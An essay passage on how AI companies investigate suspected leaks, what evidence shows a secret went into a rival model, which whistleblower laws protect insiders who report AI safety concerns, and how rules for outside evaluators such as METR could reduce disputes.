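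### Proving that a secret went into a model

If its case had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used what the engineers allegedly took. In ordinary industries, outsiders can sometimes see signs of such use. Beck Reed Riden describes a software case in which the rival's product had the same odd bugs as the original, and two other cases in which a company suddenly made something it had never been able to make.

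The closest precedent is a 2019 case about self-driving cars. WeRide said that its former chief executive and a former hardware manager had taken its code to a new company, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated driving skills that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide also put its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put theirs on the bumper or mirror. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The court granted a preliminary injunction without a direct comparison of the two companies' code.

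Fast progress is much weaker evidence of a leak when the product is an AI model, because every leading developer keeps releasing better ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 60 per cent chance of making a particular advance within three months if it has the secret and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the advance raises the probability of a leak from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent. In the WeRide case, if the expert was right, the chance of such progress without the code was close to zero.

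The strength of the evidence depends partly on what was leaked. A canary string can show that a rival trained on a stolen dataset, but a stolen training method may leave no recognisable text in the model's answers. Two companies may also arrive at the same method from the same published paper. A shared mistake, or a shared unusual setting that doesn't help the model, would be better evidence of a leak than a shared method that works well, since both companies might have chosen that method independently.

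The best evidence is probably in the rival's development records. If its engineers tried 40 versions of a technique before finding the right one, they probably developed it themselves. If the finished technique appears in their code the week a new colleague arrives, with no earlier experiments, the rival needs to explain where it came from. But the company suing usually can't see these records until a judge has allowed the case to proceed. Some companies with good claims will therefore lose early, but allowing every case to proceed would let any company search a rival's files on a suspicion.

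### What the law protects

Some unauthorised disclosures expose a danger or a crime, and the law protects a few of them. The table covers three American rules and one European law.

| Law | What someone can report | To whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic AI risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | The developer can't forbid the report or retaliate for it |
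| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court in a sealed filing | Immunity from liability under trade-secret law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | A possible violation of securities law | Staff of the SEC, the US financial markets regulator | Nobody may impede the report, for example by enforcing a confidentiality agreement |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, to which the EU's AI Act adds breaches of that act | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Retaliation is illegal |

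SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

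The act also affects how much evidence a company needs. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That is a higher standard than "more likely than not". A company therefore takes a legal risk if it dismisses a suspected leaker on weak evidence when that person has recently made a protected report.

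The trade-secret immunity stops a company from winning damages under trade-secret law, but doesn't itself stop the company from dismissing the person. The SEC rule helps only if the problem might involve securities law. An unsafe model doesn't qualify by itself, although lying to investors about its safety might.

None of the three American rules lists journalists or outside evaluators as recipients. The EU directive protects some public disclosures, such as those made after an authority has failed to act in time or when the danger is imminent. An evaluator isn't normally a public authority, even if the company has hired it to look for this kind of problem.

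Whether the law protects an employee who raises a concern can therefore depend on who they tell. Balesni told the Wall Street Journal that he had discussed his proposal on opaque AI designs with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive. SB 53 might cover those discussions if they concerned a catastrophic risk and he was one of the employees it protects. It wouldn't cover sending the same proposal to Greenblatt, whether or not OpenAI had authorised it.

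### Where insiders actually take their concerns

Many insiders go to the press. In *Anonymous Sources*, AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, reviewed 30 selected anonymous cases from between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as related to AI safety. The number of insiders per case ranged from one to more than 30, and in most of the 16 cases they reached the public mainly through journalists. AIWI says that anonymous disclosures in that year outnumbered all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade.

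Some leaks had clear effects. After an anonymous Meta employee revealed rules that let chatbots talk to children in romantic or sensual ways, Meta confirmed that the document was real and changed it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that it had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and AIWI reports that METR corroborated this.

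Other effects are less certain. AIWI notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after former employees described its handling of sexual images in an article, but police may well have planned the raid before then. The 16 cases also include delays in financing OpenAI's data centres and the departure of xAI's founders, which aren't safety problems in the narrow sense. Because AIWI chose cases that had become public, the review can't show how often insiders reported something and nobody listened, or how many stayed silent.

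The review shows that the laws above don't match how insiders raise concerns. If most concerns go to journalists, many of the people who raise them have little protection under the American rules, and a company looking for the source of a leak will sometimes be looking for a whistleblower, whether or not it intends to.

### The case for secrecy and the case for speaking

AI companies have a good argument for strict rules. Stolen techniques can be worth as much to a rival as a large increase in computing power. Conversations leave few traces, so a company that waits for near-certainty may never be able to act against someone who leaks by talking. Leaks can also make AI less safe. If a technique makes a model more capable but harder to monitor, publishing it helps other companies copy it. And if a company can't trust its safety researchers with its designs, it may stop sharing them, even though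 those researchers are the people best placed to spot a danger.

A company may also have decent reasons not to explain a dismissal in public. An explanation could reveal the secret again, show other leakers how to avoid detection, or expose messages from colleagues who did nothing wrong.

Staff and evaluators can answer that secrecy has little value if it hides the dangers it is supposed to contain. Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. Hindustan Times also reports that the three researchers worried OpenAI would use their dismissal to close off independent oversight. Korbak is a party to the dispute and was passing on what others had told him, so his account is limited evidence of how widespread the fear is. But the dismissals could plausibly cause such fear even if OpenAI was right about all three.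 Their colleagues can't tell which act led to the dismissals, so cautious ones will avoid anything that resembles what the three are known to have done, including talking to METR.

The threshold should account for this harm. Suppose a wrongful dismissal does nine times as much harm as leaving a leaker in place, not counting the safety reports that frightened colleagues never make. If those lost reports add ten times the harm of leaving a leaker in place, the total rises to 19 times and the threshold rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Dismissing an actual leaker without explanation can also frighten staff, so to avoid this harm the company also has to show them how what the person did differs from their own everyday work.

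Punishment deters leaks only if leaking makes punishment much more likely. A researcher who thinks an authorised call to an evaluator is nearly as likely to be punished as an unauthorised one has less reason to ask for permission.

### Reasons, reviewers and rules

The easiest remedy is to give the employee written reasons. A letter could name the information, the date, the recipient and the rule without making any of it public. The employee could then point to a public source for the information or produce the email authorising the conversation. The company should also state in the letter whether it is accusing the person of leaking or only of breaking a rule. If it is 99 per cent sure that someone used an unapproved app but 8 per cent sure that they were the source of an article, it should impose the usual penalty for using the app, because an 8 per cent suspicion of leaking doesn't justify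 a harsher one.

Some evidence is too sensitive to show the person accused, but an outside reviewer, such as a retired judge bound by confidentiality, could examine it. A reviewer who reads only the security team's summary offers little protection, because a summary can omit important weaknesses in the case, as the FBI's report on Kelley did. The reviewer should see the full list of people who had access, the other ways the team thought the information might have leaked, and the number of innocent employees who behaved the same way. The company and the accused should both have a say in choosing the reviewer, since one who depends on the company for future work may hesitate to disagree with it.

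A review takes time, and the suspect might leak again during it. The company can reduce that risk by removing the suspect's access to the project, which requires much less evidence than a dismissal. But it should set a deadline for the review, because even a suspect on full pay suffers while waiting, as Kelley did.

Clear rules could prevent some of these disputes. In October 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement giving METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. Under terms like these, a conversation with METR wouldn't be suspicious in itself, and an employee who described a secret architecture couldn't easily claim to have misunderstood the rule.

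But the exclusion covers the subject that worried the dismissed OpenAI researchers most. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, an Anthropic employee may not be free to tell METR why. As a compromise, staff could be allowed to report the effect without revealing the technique. OpenAI did this publicly with Astra, and an evaluator could test such a claim without seeing the design. The evaluator would still struggle to judge whether the next version will be worse, so a few of the evaluator's staff might need access to the architecture under stricter conditions.

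Evaluators also need to know what they can publish. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. Rules for staff should name an approved way to message evaluators and a person who can clear documents before they leave the company. If that person keeps a copy of each cleared document, an investigator can later compare the copies with a leaked article in an afternoon, without asking anyone to unlock a phone.
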